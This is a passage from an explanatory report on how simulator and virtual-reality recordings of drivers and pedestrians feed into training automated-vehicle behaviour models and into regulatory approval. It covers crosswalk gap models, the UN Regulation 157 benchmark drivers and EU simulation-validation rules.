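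The rarity of crashes can't explain the small differences between the Ohio classes, however. If one group crashes twice as often as another, the expected ratio of their crash rates is 2 whether crashes are common or rare. Having few crashes makes the estimate less certain but doesn't push it toward 1. Unreliable virtual scores, however, do shrink the ratio. If a fifth of the drivers in each of the two extreme classes really belonged in the other, the observed ratio of 1.23 would reflect an underlying ratio of about 1.4. That difference would matter to a researcher studying whether virtual driving involves the right skills, but a licensing office has only the unreliable score to use.

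Because crashes are rare, researchers can measure something more frequent instead. *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, a trial protocol, uses a smartphone app to count hard braking per 100 miles. Road tests are another substitute, and they seem to reflect ordinary driving fairly well. Safety+Health's *Road tests accurately reflect older drivers’ natural driving* describes a study in which cameras recorded 103 older drivers for two weeks. The drivers made the same kinds of errors as on a road test, but made more of them in everyday driving.

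The agreement is probably weak partly because being good at one driving task doesn't reliably make someone good at others. Within each of Groeger and Murphy's simulators, people who did well at one task were often no better than average at another. On the road, the number of errors a driver made in one category was also largely unrelated to the number in other categories. If driving consists of many separate skills, we should not expect a test of sudden braking to predict how well someone uses their mirrors, even in the same car.

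## Training machines on virtually recorded people

A car that relies on virtual recordings can repeat the same mistake at every crossing, whereas an examiner who trusts a simulator score misjudges one driver at a time. The recordings reach an automated car in stages. Programmers first use them to fit a behavior model, such as one that predicts from the length of a gap in traffic whether a pedestrian will step out. The model then controls artificial pedestrians or drivers in a simulated town. Finally, the software that chooses the car's speed and path practices among these artificial people, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favors those that earn more reward. Real people take part only in the first stage, so a difference between virtual and real behavior can pass from the recordings to the car unnoticed.

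### From a recording to a braking decision

At the Virginia crosswalk described earlier, the critical gap was 5.12 seconds on the street and 7 seconds in the virtual copy. Suppose that one programmer fits a model to the street data and another fits one to the virtual data. Both use a logistic curve for the chance that a pedestrian enters a gap of *g* seconds:

P(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − c) / s))

Here *c* is the critical gap, and *s* controls how gradually people go from refusing gaps to accepting them. The figures below are based on an assumed *s* of 1 second.

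| Gap in traffic | Chance of entering, virtual model | Chance of entering, street model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 2% | 11% |
| 4 s | 5% | 25% |
| 5.5 s | 18% | 59% |
| 7 s | 50% | 87% |
| 9 s | 88% | 98% |

The two curves are always 1.88 seconds apart, but their predictions differ by 9 percentage points for a 3-second gap and by 41 for a 5.5-second gap. The virtual model would look fairly accurate to a developer who checked it mainly against very short and very long gaps.

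Now suppose that an automated car traveling at 40 km/h is 5.5 seconds, or 61 meters, from the crosswalk. Someone walking at 1.4 meters per second needs 5 seconds to cross two 3.5-meter lanes, which leaves half a second to spare if the car doesn't slow down. The planner can ease off now, or it can keep its speed and brake hard if the pedestrian steps out. If hard braking is four times as costly as easing off, easing off is the better choice when

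4 × P > 1

which means when P is above 25 percent. With the street model, P is 59 percent and the car eases off. With the virtual model, P is 18 percent and the car keeps its speed. According to that model, keeping speed costs on average 0.7 times as much as easing off, but on the real street it costs 2.4 times as much. In 1,000 such encounters, about 590 people would step out, and the virtual model would have predicted 180.

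The error doesn't always change what the car does. If the planner penalizes hard braking more than 5.5 times as heavily as easing off, the car eases off with either model, and if it penalizes hard braking less than 1.7 times as heavily, the car keeps its speed with either. The behavioral gap can therefore go unnoticed with a very cautious planner. It may reappear when the company adjusts the planner to make rides less hesitant, even though the behavior model hasn't changed. If people are bolder in the headset than on the street, as in the step-back experiment, the car will instead slow down for people who would have waited.

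Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse. A planner trained among overcautious simulated pedestrians will learn that keeping its speed is usually rewarded, so it may stop slowing down for them at all. It would then approach real crosswalks in a way that no car did in the original recordings, and the behavior model would have no data on how people respond.

### Errors that have nothing to do with people

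Planners that work in simulation can also fail on a real road because simulated sensors and vehicle physics are inaccurate. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measured these errors without any pedestrians or other drivers. The researchers ran a small-scale car around an indoor track with obstacles and repeated the runs in a simulated copy. On one layout, driving software that used a depth sensor failed in four of eight real runs and in none of the simulated ones. When they gave the software the exact positions of the obstacles, it succeeded every time in both settings, so faulty sensing caused the failures. On the same layout, camera-based software failed in all five simulated runs and in none of the real ones.

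The physics differed too. At the same throttle settings, the simulated car traveled 30 percent farther than the real one.

Better simulated sensors can nearly remove one source of error without making simulated people behave more realistically. *RealEngine* (2025) compared the paths that driving software planned from real and simulated sensor data for the same scenes. Their scores differed by about 1 percent. The surrounding traffic did not react to the car, however, so the test did not measure whether simulated people respond as real ones do.

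These sources of error are easy to confuse. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, warns that behavior models that do well in simulation may fail in real traffic, but it mentions unrealistic vehicle dynamics, interactions and rare events together. A developer could isolate the error that comes from simulated pedestrians by changing one component at a time, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did. The developer would test the car first with replayed recordings of real pedestrians, then with artificial pedestrians in the same scenes, keeping the simulated sensors and physics the same so that any change in the car's driving would come from the pedestrians. This works only while the car does roughly what the car in the recording did, because a replayed person can't react to anything new.

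### A model trained on headset crossings

*Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) describes an early model trained directly on virtual crossings. The researchers recorded 30 people, with an average age of 22.5, who wore headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Participants carried balls across a two-lane street while automated cars approached at 56 km/h, and they earned a bonus for finishing quickly and keeping away from the cars. Their 540 crossings yielded 508 accepted gaps in traffic and 1,195 rejected ones.

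The researchers used a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two kinds of cases. Its seven inputs were the car's distance and speed and the pedestrian's waiting time, walking speed, distance from the curb, distance from the crosswalk, and share of the previous second spent looking at the cars. After training on 80 percent of the gaps, the program classified 88 percent of the rest correctly. Always guessing that the pedestrian would wait would have been right about 70 percent of the time. The program identified only 73 percent of the gaps that people stepped into.

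The researchers seem to have split the gaps between training and testing at random instead of setting aside whole participants, so the program had probably seen other crossings by the people it was tested on. All the gaps also came from the same virtual street. The 88 percent therefore measures how well the program reproduces virtual behavior, including any distortions in it.

One such distortion may be visible in the results. The program identified only 55 percent of the accepted gaps when it wasn't given the car's distance, compared with 68 percent when it wasn't given the car's speed. This difference is consistent with people in headsets judging gaps by distance. But the cars usually approached at the same speed, so distance would be a good substitute for time even if people judged gaps by time. Either way, a rule based on distance would work badly on slower streets, where the same distance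 gives a pedestrian more time.

Jayaraman and colleagues compared the virtual crossings with published street studies and found similar accepted gaps and walking speeds (1.68 meters per second in the virtual crossings and 1.58 on a street). They concluded that the model could apply to real streets, but left testing it on recordings of real pedestrians for future work. The Virginia results give reason to doubt their conclusion, because accepted gaps there were also similar but critical gaps were not.

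Planners have used such models for streets as well as cars. Kalatian and Farooq (2020), in *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality*, recorded about 180 people at four places around Toronto. They replaced part of the Cox model, the survival method used in the Ohio crash study, with a neural network to estimate how long people wait before crossing. People waited longer when there were automated vehicles, wide lanes or dense traffic. Kalatian and Farooq based recommendations for traffic rules and education on these results. They also point out that designs can be dangerous if vehicles treat pedestrians as more cautious or more reckless than they are. A model trained only on crossings recorded in headsets could cause that problem.

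### Training in a simulator and testing on a road

Few researchers have trained a model on people in a simulator and then tested it on people outside one. Wei, Qin and colleagues did this in *VISTA-DZ* (2026) with drivers who had to decide whether to stop or continue when a traffic light turned yellow. In the CARLA simulator, 20 people made 961 approaches to the light using a desktop steering wheel. For the real-world data, six people made 172 approaches in an instrumented car. The model used the car's distance, speed and acceleration during the three seconds before the light changed, plus a written profile of each driver's habits.

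After training only on the 20 simulator drivers, the program correctly predicted 146 of the 172 real decisions, or 84.9 percent. The researchers also trained it on five of the six real drivers and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each driver. With every approach weighted equally, it again predicted 146 decisions correctly. Training on both the simulator drivers and five real drivers raised the total to 154. The 20 simulator drivers were therefore about as useful as five real ones, and combining the two was slightly better, although a difference of eight decisions among six people is weak evidence.

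A second experiment was less encouraging. The researchers trained five versions of the program on four-fifths of the simulator data, then tested them on the remaining fifth and on the real drivers.

| Version | Correct in the simulator | Correct on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, no driver profile | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Large network, no driver profile | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| Small network with profile | 86.0% | 78.5% |
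| The same, choosing which moments to weigh most | 88.6% | 76.7% |
| Full program | 90.2% | 70.9% |

The version that did best in the simulator did worst on the road, so a developer with only the simulator results would have chosen the wrong one. Wei and colleagues suggest that the full program was flexible enough to learn patterns specific to the simulator. Fitting a model more closely to virtual data can therefore increase its error on real people, because the model also learns whatever is peculiar to virtual behavior.

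Two versions of the full program scored 84.9 and 70.9 percent on the same real approaches. The researchers explain that the first had trained on all the simulator data and the second on only part of it. But a 14-point gap from such a modest difference suggests that the results are unstable, and the researchers used only one random starting point for training.

The tests also used some real data. Each real driver's profile included how often that person drove through a yellow light, which the researchers calculated from the real recordings. The real driving was also staged, on a dead-end road with the traffic light mounted inside the car.

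### A pedestrian with human limits

Another way to build an artificial pedestrian is to give a program human limitations and let it learn to cross the road. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, from a team led at Aalto University in Finland, takes this approach. The pedestrian trains in CARLA among 35 to 45 vehicles that travel at 20 to 50 km/h and do not give way to it.

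The simulated pedestrian receives information about only the two nearest approaching cars in each lane, up to 70 meters away. The program adds random error to the angle from which the pedestrian works out each car's distance. The resulting error in distance grows roughly with the square of the distance, so an angle error that misplaces a car by 1 meter at 20 meters misplaces it by about 9 meters at 60. A filter then estimates the car's speed and acceleration from these unreliable distances.

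Every 0.3 seconds, the pedestrian chooses to stop, walk, run or step back. Its movement starts to change about 0.35 seconds after the choice, to imitate the time that nerves and muscles need. The program uses the following rewards to learn which choice to make.

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Progress across the road | Up to +5 |
| Being hit | −120 |
| A car coming within 3 meters | −3 |
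| Each second that passes | −0.2 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |

The designers chose these values, so the pedestrian did not learn how much people fear a collision or dislike waiting. It loses one point every five seconds, which happens to be the rate in the Munich coin game. Being hit is about 160 points worse than crossing safely. By these numbers, it should accept up to a 0.6 percent chance of being hit to save five seconds. The real limit is higher because the training method also gives less weight to later rewards.

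In 10,000 simulated attempts, the trained pedestrian crossed safely 82.3 percent of the time, ran out of time in 10.2 percent and was hit in 7.5 percent, which is much higher than 0.6 percent. This is a large improvement on CARLA's default pedestrian, which was hit in 23.3 percent, but someone who crossed four roads a day with the trained pedestrian's collision rate would be hit about twice a week. The rate is this high partly because the simulated cars don't give way. In a second simulated town, it rose to 9.5 percent, then fell to 8.2 percent after more training there. This tests transfer between two simulations, and the paper acknowledges that it does not establish transfer to real streets.

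### Where the ten behaviors come from

The argument for calling this pedestrian human-like is that it reproduces ten behaviors reported in earlier research. Judging by their titles and descriptions, the studies the paper cites for these behaviors come from two kinds of setting.

| Mainly from real streets | Mainly from controlled experiments |
|---|---|
| Hesitating before entering the road | Accepting more gaps when cars will take longer to arrive |
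| Accepting a gap after a long wait that one refused earlier | Accepting more gaps when cars are faster but arrive equally soon |
| Starting to cross, then returning to the curb | Crossing earlier when a yielding car approaches slowly |
| Running or stepping back from danger | Crossing earlier when a yielding car stops farther away |
| Crossing all lanes at once in light traffic | |
| Crossing lane by lane in dense traffic | |

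All four behaviors in the right-hand column concern whether someone will step in front of an approaching car, which is what a planner most needs to predict. The effect of speed is the most doubtful, because one of the cited studies is the CAVE experiment, in which speed had the opposite effect to the one in the Mumbai videos. If simulators partly produce the effect, the artificial pedestrian would be credited for reproducing an error, and a car trained with it would learn that approaching faster encourages people to step out.

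Comparing an artificial pedestrian trained on simulator recordings with people in a simulator is a circular check. Any difference between how people behave in the simulator and on real streets affects both the artificial pedestrian and the human data, so close agreement between them can't reveal it.

One reply to this objection is that the Aalto pedestrian did not train on the human data, so nobody built the effect of speed into it directly. The effect appeared once the program had noisy perception and a reason to hurry, which suggests that human limitations could produce it on a real street too. However, the designers knew which behaviors they wanted when they chose the limitations and rewards. The comparison also mostly concerns the direction of the effect. The pedestrian's crossing times do not exactly match the human ones, and the paper calls for closer calibration with field data.

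### Replacing CARLA's default pedestrian

*Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (January 2026) tested how a simulated pedestrian affects the car that encounters it. The researchers replaced CARLA's default pedestrian, which follows a path and makes no real decision about crossing, with COMMOTIONS. This model simulates perception, decision-making and movement, and it can generate many pedestrians with different abilities. A car controlled by either Autoware or CARLA's simple built-in driver approached a zebra crossing at 30 km/h. The pedestrian appeared 2 meters from the curb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away.

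With the human-like pedestrian, neither car had a collision in 80 runs, while the default pedestrian was involved in several. The human-like pedestrian crossed first in about 10 percent of runs with a 6-second approach and in nearly all runs with an 18-second approach, while the default pedestrian showed no clear pattern. With CARLA's driver and a 6-second approach, the car braked abruptly in more than 80 percent of runs with the default pedestrian and less than 20 percent with the human-like one.

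These results support the claim that the new pedestrian is more sensible, but they don't show that the car is safe. Even if the true collision rate were nearly 4 percent, 80 runs would contain no collision about one time in 20. COMMOTIONS has its own circularity problem, because its developers matched it to how pedestrians and drivers behaved toward each other in linked simulators. If those participants were more cautious than people on a street, braking on a real street could be less smooth than these results suggest.

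To find dangerous encounters, the researchers ran 60 simulations for each of 100 artificial individuals, looking for the timing that produced the shortest time gap between the pedestrian and the car reaching the point where their paths crossed. For eight individuals, that gap fell below 1.5 seconds. The researchers then adjusted the distance at which CARLA's driver begins an emergency stop, separately using the eight risky cases, randomly timed human-like pedestrians, and a "jaywalker" model that may dash out, freeze or turn back. The table shows how each version of the car performed with the 100 human-like individuals.

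| Pedestrians used to adjust the car | Average time between pedestrian and car | Shortest time | Runs with abrupt braking | Average delay to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Risky human-like | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Random human-like | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

The comparison is biased toward the car adjusted with the risky human-like cases, because those eight cases were also in the final test. Still, the experiment shows that errors in simulated pedestrian behavior can carry over into a car's behavior. The car adjusted with the exaggerated jaywalker braked too early and lost five times as much time as the car adjusted with the risky cases. Unrealistically cautious pedestrians would make a car brake too late.

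### Road users learned from street recordings

Developers can avoid the virtual behavioral gap by training artificial road users on recordings of real traffic. The usual method is behavior cloning, in which a program learns to copy what a person did in each recorded situation. The automated-driving company Waymo runs the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores such systems on how realistically their artificial road users move.

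Training on real recordings doesn't guarantee realistic behavior, though. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained three such models on drone recordings of German motorways. When the models drove by themselves, their crash rates were 45 to 63 percent. Three older models that follow simple rules about speed and distance, with settings fitted to the same recordings, almost never crashed. A likely reason is that small errors accumulate, because a cloned driver that drifts slightly out of position faces a situation that isn't in the recordings, responds badly and drifts farther. Models cloned from virtual recordings would have the same weakness, in addition to any difference between virtual and real behavior.

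The model with a 63 percent crash rate matched the recorded drivers more closely than any other model in its overall distributions of speed, acceleration, following distance and speed relative to the car ahead, so comparing these distributions did not reveal the problem.

Jiang and colleagues then trained an automated car among each kind of artificial driver and tested it among all of them. The car that had practiced with this crash-prone model performed best or nearly best on average. Practice with drivers that moved at random and crashed even more was much less useful. The researchers suggest that practice with difficult drivers can prepare a car to cope, provided that those drivers' behavior still has some structure. No measure of likeness reliably identified the best training partners. The measure that worked on the motorway picked the worst partner when the task was to take an object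 from a person's hand.

How much harm a gap between virtual and real behavior does therefore depends on the use. A car might benefit from practicing among pedestrians who are bolder than real ones. But a planner that predicts whether someone will step into the road needs correct probabilities, and so does a company estimating how often its car will have a collision. The evidence that harsher practice helps is also incomplete, because the final tests used only other artificial drivers.

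Models trained on street recordings can also have a behavioral gap, between the city where the recordings were made and other cities. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) studies what happens when simulated drivers trained on recordings from Boston move to Singapore, where people drive on the other side of the road and follow different rules. It scores the simulated drivers' realism against recordings of Singapore drivers.

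### Dangerous encounters

The main argument for virtual data is that street recordings contain few near-collisions. If one crossing in 10,000 nearly ends in a collision and 2,000 people a day use a crosswalk, a camera there would record one near-collision every five days and take almost 14 years to collect 1,000. In a laboratory, 50 people could each face 20 simulated ones within a week. A hundred cameras could collect 1,000 in 50 days, but they couldn't record responses to a vehicle that doesn't exist yet.

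Someone who has already faced 19 near-collisions in the laboratory will be ready for the next one and knows that it won't hurt. Developers can still use the laboratory recordings to find out what a car might have to deal with, such as a pedestrian who freezes or turns back halfway. A fault that a simulated pedestrian exposes in the car matters as long as a real person could do the same thing, however rarely. The recordings are much less suitable for estimating how often real people would do it.

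A developer could therefore use street recordings for ordinary crossings and add virtual ones for emergencies, which would limit the behavioral gap to situations with little other data. The gap may also be smaller in emergencies, since drivers in the Iowa experiment took almost the same time to brake in a sudden emergency in the simulator as on the test track. It is not known whether pedestrians' emergency reactions carry over equally well, and a planner needs to predict which way they will move as well as how soon.

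## Approving automated vehicles with human benchmarks and simulated evidence

In Europe and Japan, a manufacturer needs approval from a public authority before it can sell an automated car, and that decision can rely on substitutes for real human behavior in three ways. The authority may compare the car with a human benchmark model, a formula for how a competent driver would respond. The manufacturer may submit results from tests of the car among simulated drivers and pedestrians. If the car relies on a person to take over or stay awake, the manufacturer also needs evidence that people will respond in time, and some of that evidence may come from simulators.

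### The benchmark drivers in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide what is preventable, the regulation describes three emergencies: another car cuts in from the next lane, the car ahead changes lanes and reveals a stopped one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. An authority can simulate how a "competent and careful human driver" would respond, and the automated car should avoid any collision that the simulated driver avoids.

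The regulation offers two models of this driver, both of which can brake but not steer. In performance model 1, the driver reacts to a cut-in only after the center of the other car has moved more than 0.375 meters from the center of its lane, since cars often wander that far without changing lanes. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) is below 2 seconds. Deceleration rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

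Performance model 2, called the Fuzzy Safety Model, tries to anticipate danger. It first checks whether a car that is moving sideways will reach its path before it has passed that car:

lateral distance / lateral speed < (gap + length of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 s

If so, the model calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score, PFS, rises as the gap becomes too short to stop comfortably if the other car brakes hard. The critical score, CFS, rises as the gap becomes too short for comfortable braking even if the other car keeps its speed. The model's deceleration, in m/s², is

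4 × PFS, if CFS = 0

4 + 2 × CFS, if CFS > 0

This braking starts after a 0.75-second delay and never exceeds 6 m/s², so model 2 brakes earlier but less hard than model 1.

### A worked cut-in

Suppose an automated car is traveling at 108 km/h and a car ahead in the next lane is traveling at 72 km/h, so the gap shrinks by 10 meters every second. The lanes are 3.5 meters wide, and each car is 1.9 meters wide and 4.5 meters long. The slower car begins moving toward the automated car's lane at 1 meter per second, and after 1.6 seconds it starts to enter the automated car's path.

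Model 1 starts to brake after 0.375 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.525 seconds, when the gap has shrunk by 15.3 meters. It needs another 9.5 meters to match the other car's speed. It therefore avoids a collision only if the gap was at least 24.7 meters when the other car began to move.

Model 2 detects the danger as soon as the sideways movement begins. The gap shrinks by 7.5 meters during the model's delay and by 10.6 meters during braking, so a starting gap of 18.1 meters is enough.

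The regulation also contains a numerical limit that does not depend on either model. As *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains, the car should avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a threshold that depends on speed. The threshold corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after 0.35 seconds:

closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s

The regulation applies this limit when the other car's wheel is 30 centimeters past the lane marking. In the example, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 meters. The wheel reaches the 30-centimeter point after about 1.1 seconds, so the original gap would have to be 22.8 meters.

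| Standard | Smallest original gap at which the collision counts as preventable |
|---|---|
| Model 1 | 24.7 m |
| Numerical limit | 22.8 m |
| Model 2 | 18.1 m |

If an automated car hits a vehicle that started to cut in 20 meters ahead, the collision is preventable according to model 2 but not according to model 1. The regulation says that "guidance can be taken" from both models and doesn't rank them.

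The example also exposes a weakness in model 1: most of its delay is fixed, so it reacts only slightly sooner to a faster cut-in. If the other car moves sideways at 2 meters per second instead of 1, it enters the automated car's path after 0.8 seconds instead of 1.6, but model 1 starts braking only about 0.2 seconds earlier, at 1.34 seconds. Braking therefore starts half a second after the two paths overlap, whereas in the slower cut-in it starts just before they do.

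### Where the numbers came from

At a closing speed of 10 meters per second, every extra tenth of a second in a driver model's reaction time adds a meter to the gap it needs. If the reaction times came from a simulator in which people brake later than on a road, an automated vehicle could meet the benchmark despite collisions that real drivers could avoid.

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no sources or reasons for the values in model 1. They refer readers to a 2022 safety framework from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association for some of the background. Neither the regulation nor their paper establishes whether any of the values came from a driving-simulator experiment. The regulation says the values represent attentive drivers in cars with driver assistance, so they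 may not have been meant to describe a person driving without it.

Model 2 has a better-documented history. Mattas and colleagues, who developed it, explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) that the models then in the regulation either did nothing or braked fully. Real drivers often slow down gently before a situation becomes an emergency. They compared four models with drone recordings of traffic on German highways and found that theirs best separated preventable situations from unpreventable ones. The recordings showed ordinary driving, so they contained few emergencies. Model 2 has the same 0.75-second delay as model 1, and its braking builds up at the same rate. Its developers probably borrowed both values, in which case the doubt about their origin extends to model 2.

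Some newer models do rely on simulators. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a model whose developers adjusted its settings by hand until it reproduced human behavior in two situations. For rear-end conflicts, they used braking times from simulator and field experiments, and decelerations from real traffic. For a vehicle crossing into the driver's lane from the opposite direction, they used a British simulator study. If a regulator adopted such a model as a benchmark, any difference between how people drove in that study and how they drive on real roads could become part of the legal standard for every manufacturer.

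### Testing the models on 38 near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested both UN models on real cut-ins from a study that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers in their own cars. They narrowed 685 events to 38 near-crashes in which an attentive driver had braked to avoid the other car, and reconstructed both cars' movements for each from video and radar. They then removed the driver's reaction, so that the car continued at a constant speed until the model being tested triggered braking. The other car always followed its recorded path.

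| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical start of braking, compared with the human | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked before the other car entered the lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Model 1 braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. It did not brake in the four other events, but none of them ended in a crash. Its three crashes all involved cars that moved sideways quickly, as one would expect from its fixed delay.

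Model 2 braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, and in five of them by more than 2 seconds. It once braked for a car that was still two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 is neither competent nor careful and that model 2 may be too careful. They argue that such models need substantial improvement and testing on real near-crashes if regulations are to include them at all.

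Model 1's three crashes are less conclusive than they appear. The human drivers had no crashes because the researchers selected near-crashes, and some of those drivers may have been lucky. But only three of the original 685 events were crashes, so leaving them out can't have improved the human record much. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash, so model 1 crashed in 3 of those 24, or 13 percent. With so few events, the 95 percent interval runs from about 3 to 32 percent.

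The late braking is firmer evidence because it appeared in most of the events. The comparison may even make model 1 look better than it should, because a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than these people did. Two-thirds of them were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was more careful than average.

### A benchmark as a norm

One defense of the UN models is that a benchmark may set a standard rather than describe what drivers do. A speed limit doesn't have to match how fast people drive, and a regulator may likewise demand braking that few drivers achieve. Regulation 157 is partly compatible with this view, since the models are guidance and automated cars are expected to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

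The defense works fairly well for model 2. Mattas and colleagues intended it to set a higher standard. An automated car doesn't have to copy the model's early braking, because the model only helps to decide which collisions are preventable. Olleja and colleagues worry that the model may brake for a harmless drift that happens to come before a sudden lane change, and so avoid a crash that no human could have avoided. A regulator who wants automated cars to be safer than people could accept that, but would have to justify the standard by its effect on safety instead of calling it the performance of a human driver.

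This defense is harder to make for model 1. A norm can be stricter than ordinary behavior, but model 1 was more lenient than the behavior of ordinary, mostly young drivers. The regulation also bases its threshold on "the simulated performance of a competent and careful human driver", which is a claim about people that evidence can contradict.

Olleja and colleagues suggest that a better model would react faster in more urgent situations, for example by accounting for the other car's sideways speed. They also mention a Waymo model, published by Engström and colleagues in 2024, in which the driver responds when events differ from what the driver expected. Regulators are still discussing the question. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a UN working group agenda for December 7–11, 2026 that includes assessments based on a competent and careful driver.

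### When simulation counts as evidence

A benchmark covers only a few well-defined emergencies. For everything else, manufacturers want to use simulation because they can't stage every dangerous situation on a track. Regulation 157 allows this, especially for situations that are difficult to test physically. The manufacturer has to show that the simulation is valid for the situation in question and that its results agree with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the track and road tests that the regulation requires.

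The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are much more detailed. They require a manufacturer to document the expertise of its staff, the assumptions behind its models, the origin of its data, how it manages its simulation software, and how it checked the results. The manufacturer must also find the settings that affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty in the output, and add safety margins where necessary.

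These rules mention simulated people but don't clearly require anyone to validate them. Validation "may consist of one or more" of several options. One is to check parts of the simulation separately, such as the sensors, the vehicle and the environment. The rules give "road user interaction" as an example of what the environment model contains. Another option is to check the vehicle model together with the environment. A manufacturer could read this as permission to concentrate on sensors and brakes.

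The rules can also be read more strictly. They define validation as checking how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended use. If a manufacturer uses simulated pedestrians to estimate how often its car will hit someone, the pedestrians' behavior is part of that use. The manufacturer must also support the assumptions in its test scenarios, and the rules include "realistic driving behaviour evaluations" as one source of evidence. But the manufacturer decides how closely the simulation must match reality, and the rules don't specify a measure of realistic human behavior.

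Physical tests don't show how a real pedestrian would behave, because the pedestrian in front of an automated car on a test track is normally a dummy that follows a planned path. If the real and simulated cars both stop 2 meters from the dummy, the manufacturer has good evidence about the sensors and brakes, but none about whether a person would have stepped out, hesitated or turned back.

The resulting error can be large even if the rest of the simulation is perfect. In the earlier crosswalk example, about three times as many pedestrians would step out as the model based on virtual data predicted. If everyone who steps out is equally likely to be hit, a simulation using this model would predict about a third of the real collisions.

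After approval, the EU requires manufacturers to report each year on how their automated cars perform on real roads, and to show that this performance is consistent with the assessment before sale. If pedestrians step into the road three times as often as predicted, the reports may reveal it, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

A March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left the simulation requirements unchanged. It made unlimited sales possible for cars that park themselves, which had been limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type each year. These cars need no human benchmark because the regulation requires them to avoid every collision with anyone or anything in their way. This requirement is realistic only because they move at no more than 30 km/h in parking areas.

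### Rules that are not yet in force

The United Nations is about to extend its rules from lane keeping to automated driving in general. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the new rules in June 2026 and that virtual testing tools will have to meet credibility criteria. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft, Regulation 185, to the participating countries on July 30. Unless more than one-fifth of those countries object within six months, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

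The forum also worked on a parallel version for a wider group of countries. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference between the two. Regulation 185 will bind the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea, and they will recognize each other's approvals. The parallel version is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada may adopt or ignore. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft template requires monitoring of the car in use and a safety case, a structured argument that the car is safe.

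A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. In a separate discussion, UN participants are considering virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in vehicle rules generally. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Britain and the European Commission have made a proposal based on Regulation 185, but that participants have yet to agree on credibility levels and safety margins. For driver assistance, where a person remains responsible, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) already has an annex on the credibility of virtual tests.

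Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act does not specify how to prove that a car meets this standard. It leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations and contains no test for simulated evidence.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves an automated driving system before sale. A company may therefore present simulated results to the public or investors without having to meet a federal rule on how realistic the simulated people are. The government can order a recall if a vehicle proves unsafe.

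### Drowsiness warnings tested in simulators

Some approvals also depend on how the person in the driver's seat behaves. Under Regulation 157, a driver normally has at least 10 seconds to respond to a take-over request before the car begins to stop by itself. The average response time in take-over experiments is 2.7 seconds, so approval does not depend on an especially fast response, though a driver who has fallen asleep may not respond at all.

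The EU requires new cars to have a system that detects drowsiness and warns the driver. Commission Delegated Regulation 2021/1341 defines drowsiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The car must warn drivers who reach level 8. Manufacturers have to test the system on people, but they may do so in a simulator, since the test needs participants who are almost asleep at the wheel.

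In *Sleepy driving on the real road and in the simulator*, Hallvig, Anund and colleagues (2013) had ten people drive on a real road and on a copy of it in an advanced moving simulator, by day and by night. Drivers were sleepier in the simulator, according to their own ratings and to recordings of their brain activity and eye movements. Driving at night increased sleepiness by a similar amount in both settings.

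Sleepiness affected driving differently in the simulator than on the road. At night, drivers' lane position became more variable in the simulator than it did on the road. They slowed down and moved left in their lane only on the road. Hallvig and colleagues judged relative validity acceptable for many measures, but urged great caution in applying simulator results to real driving.

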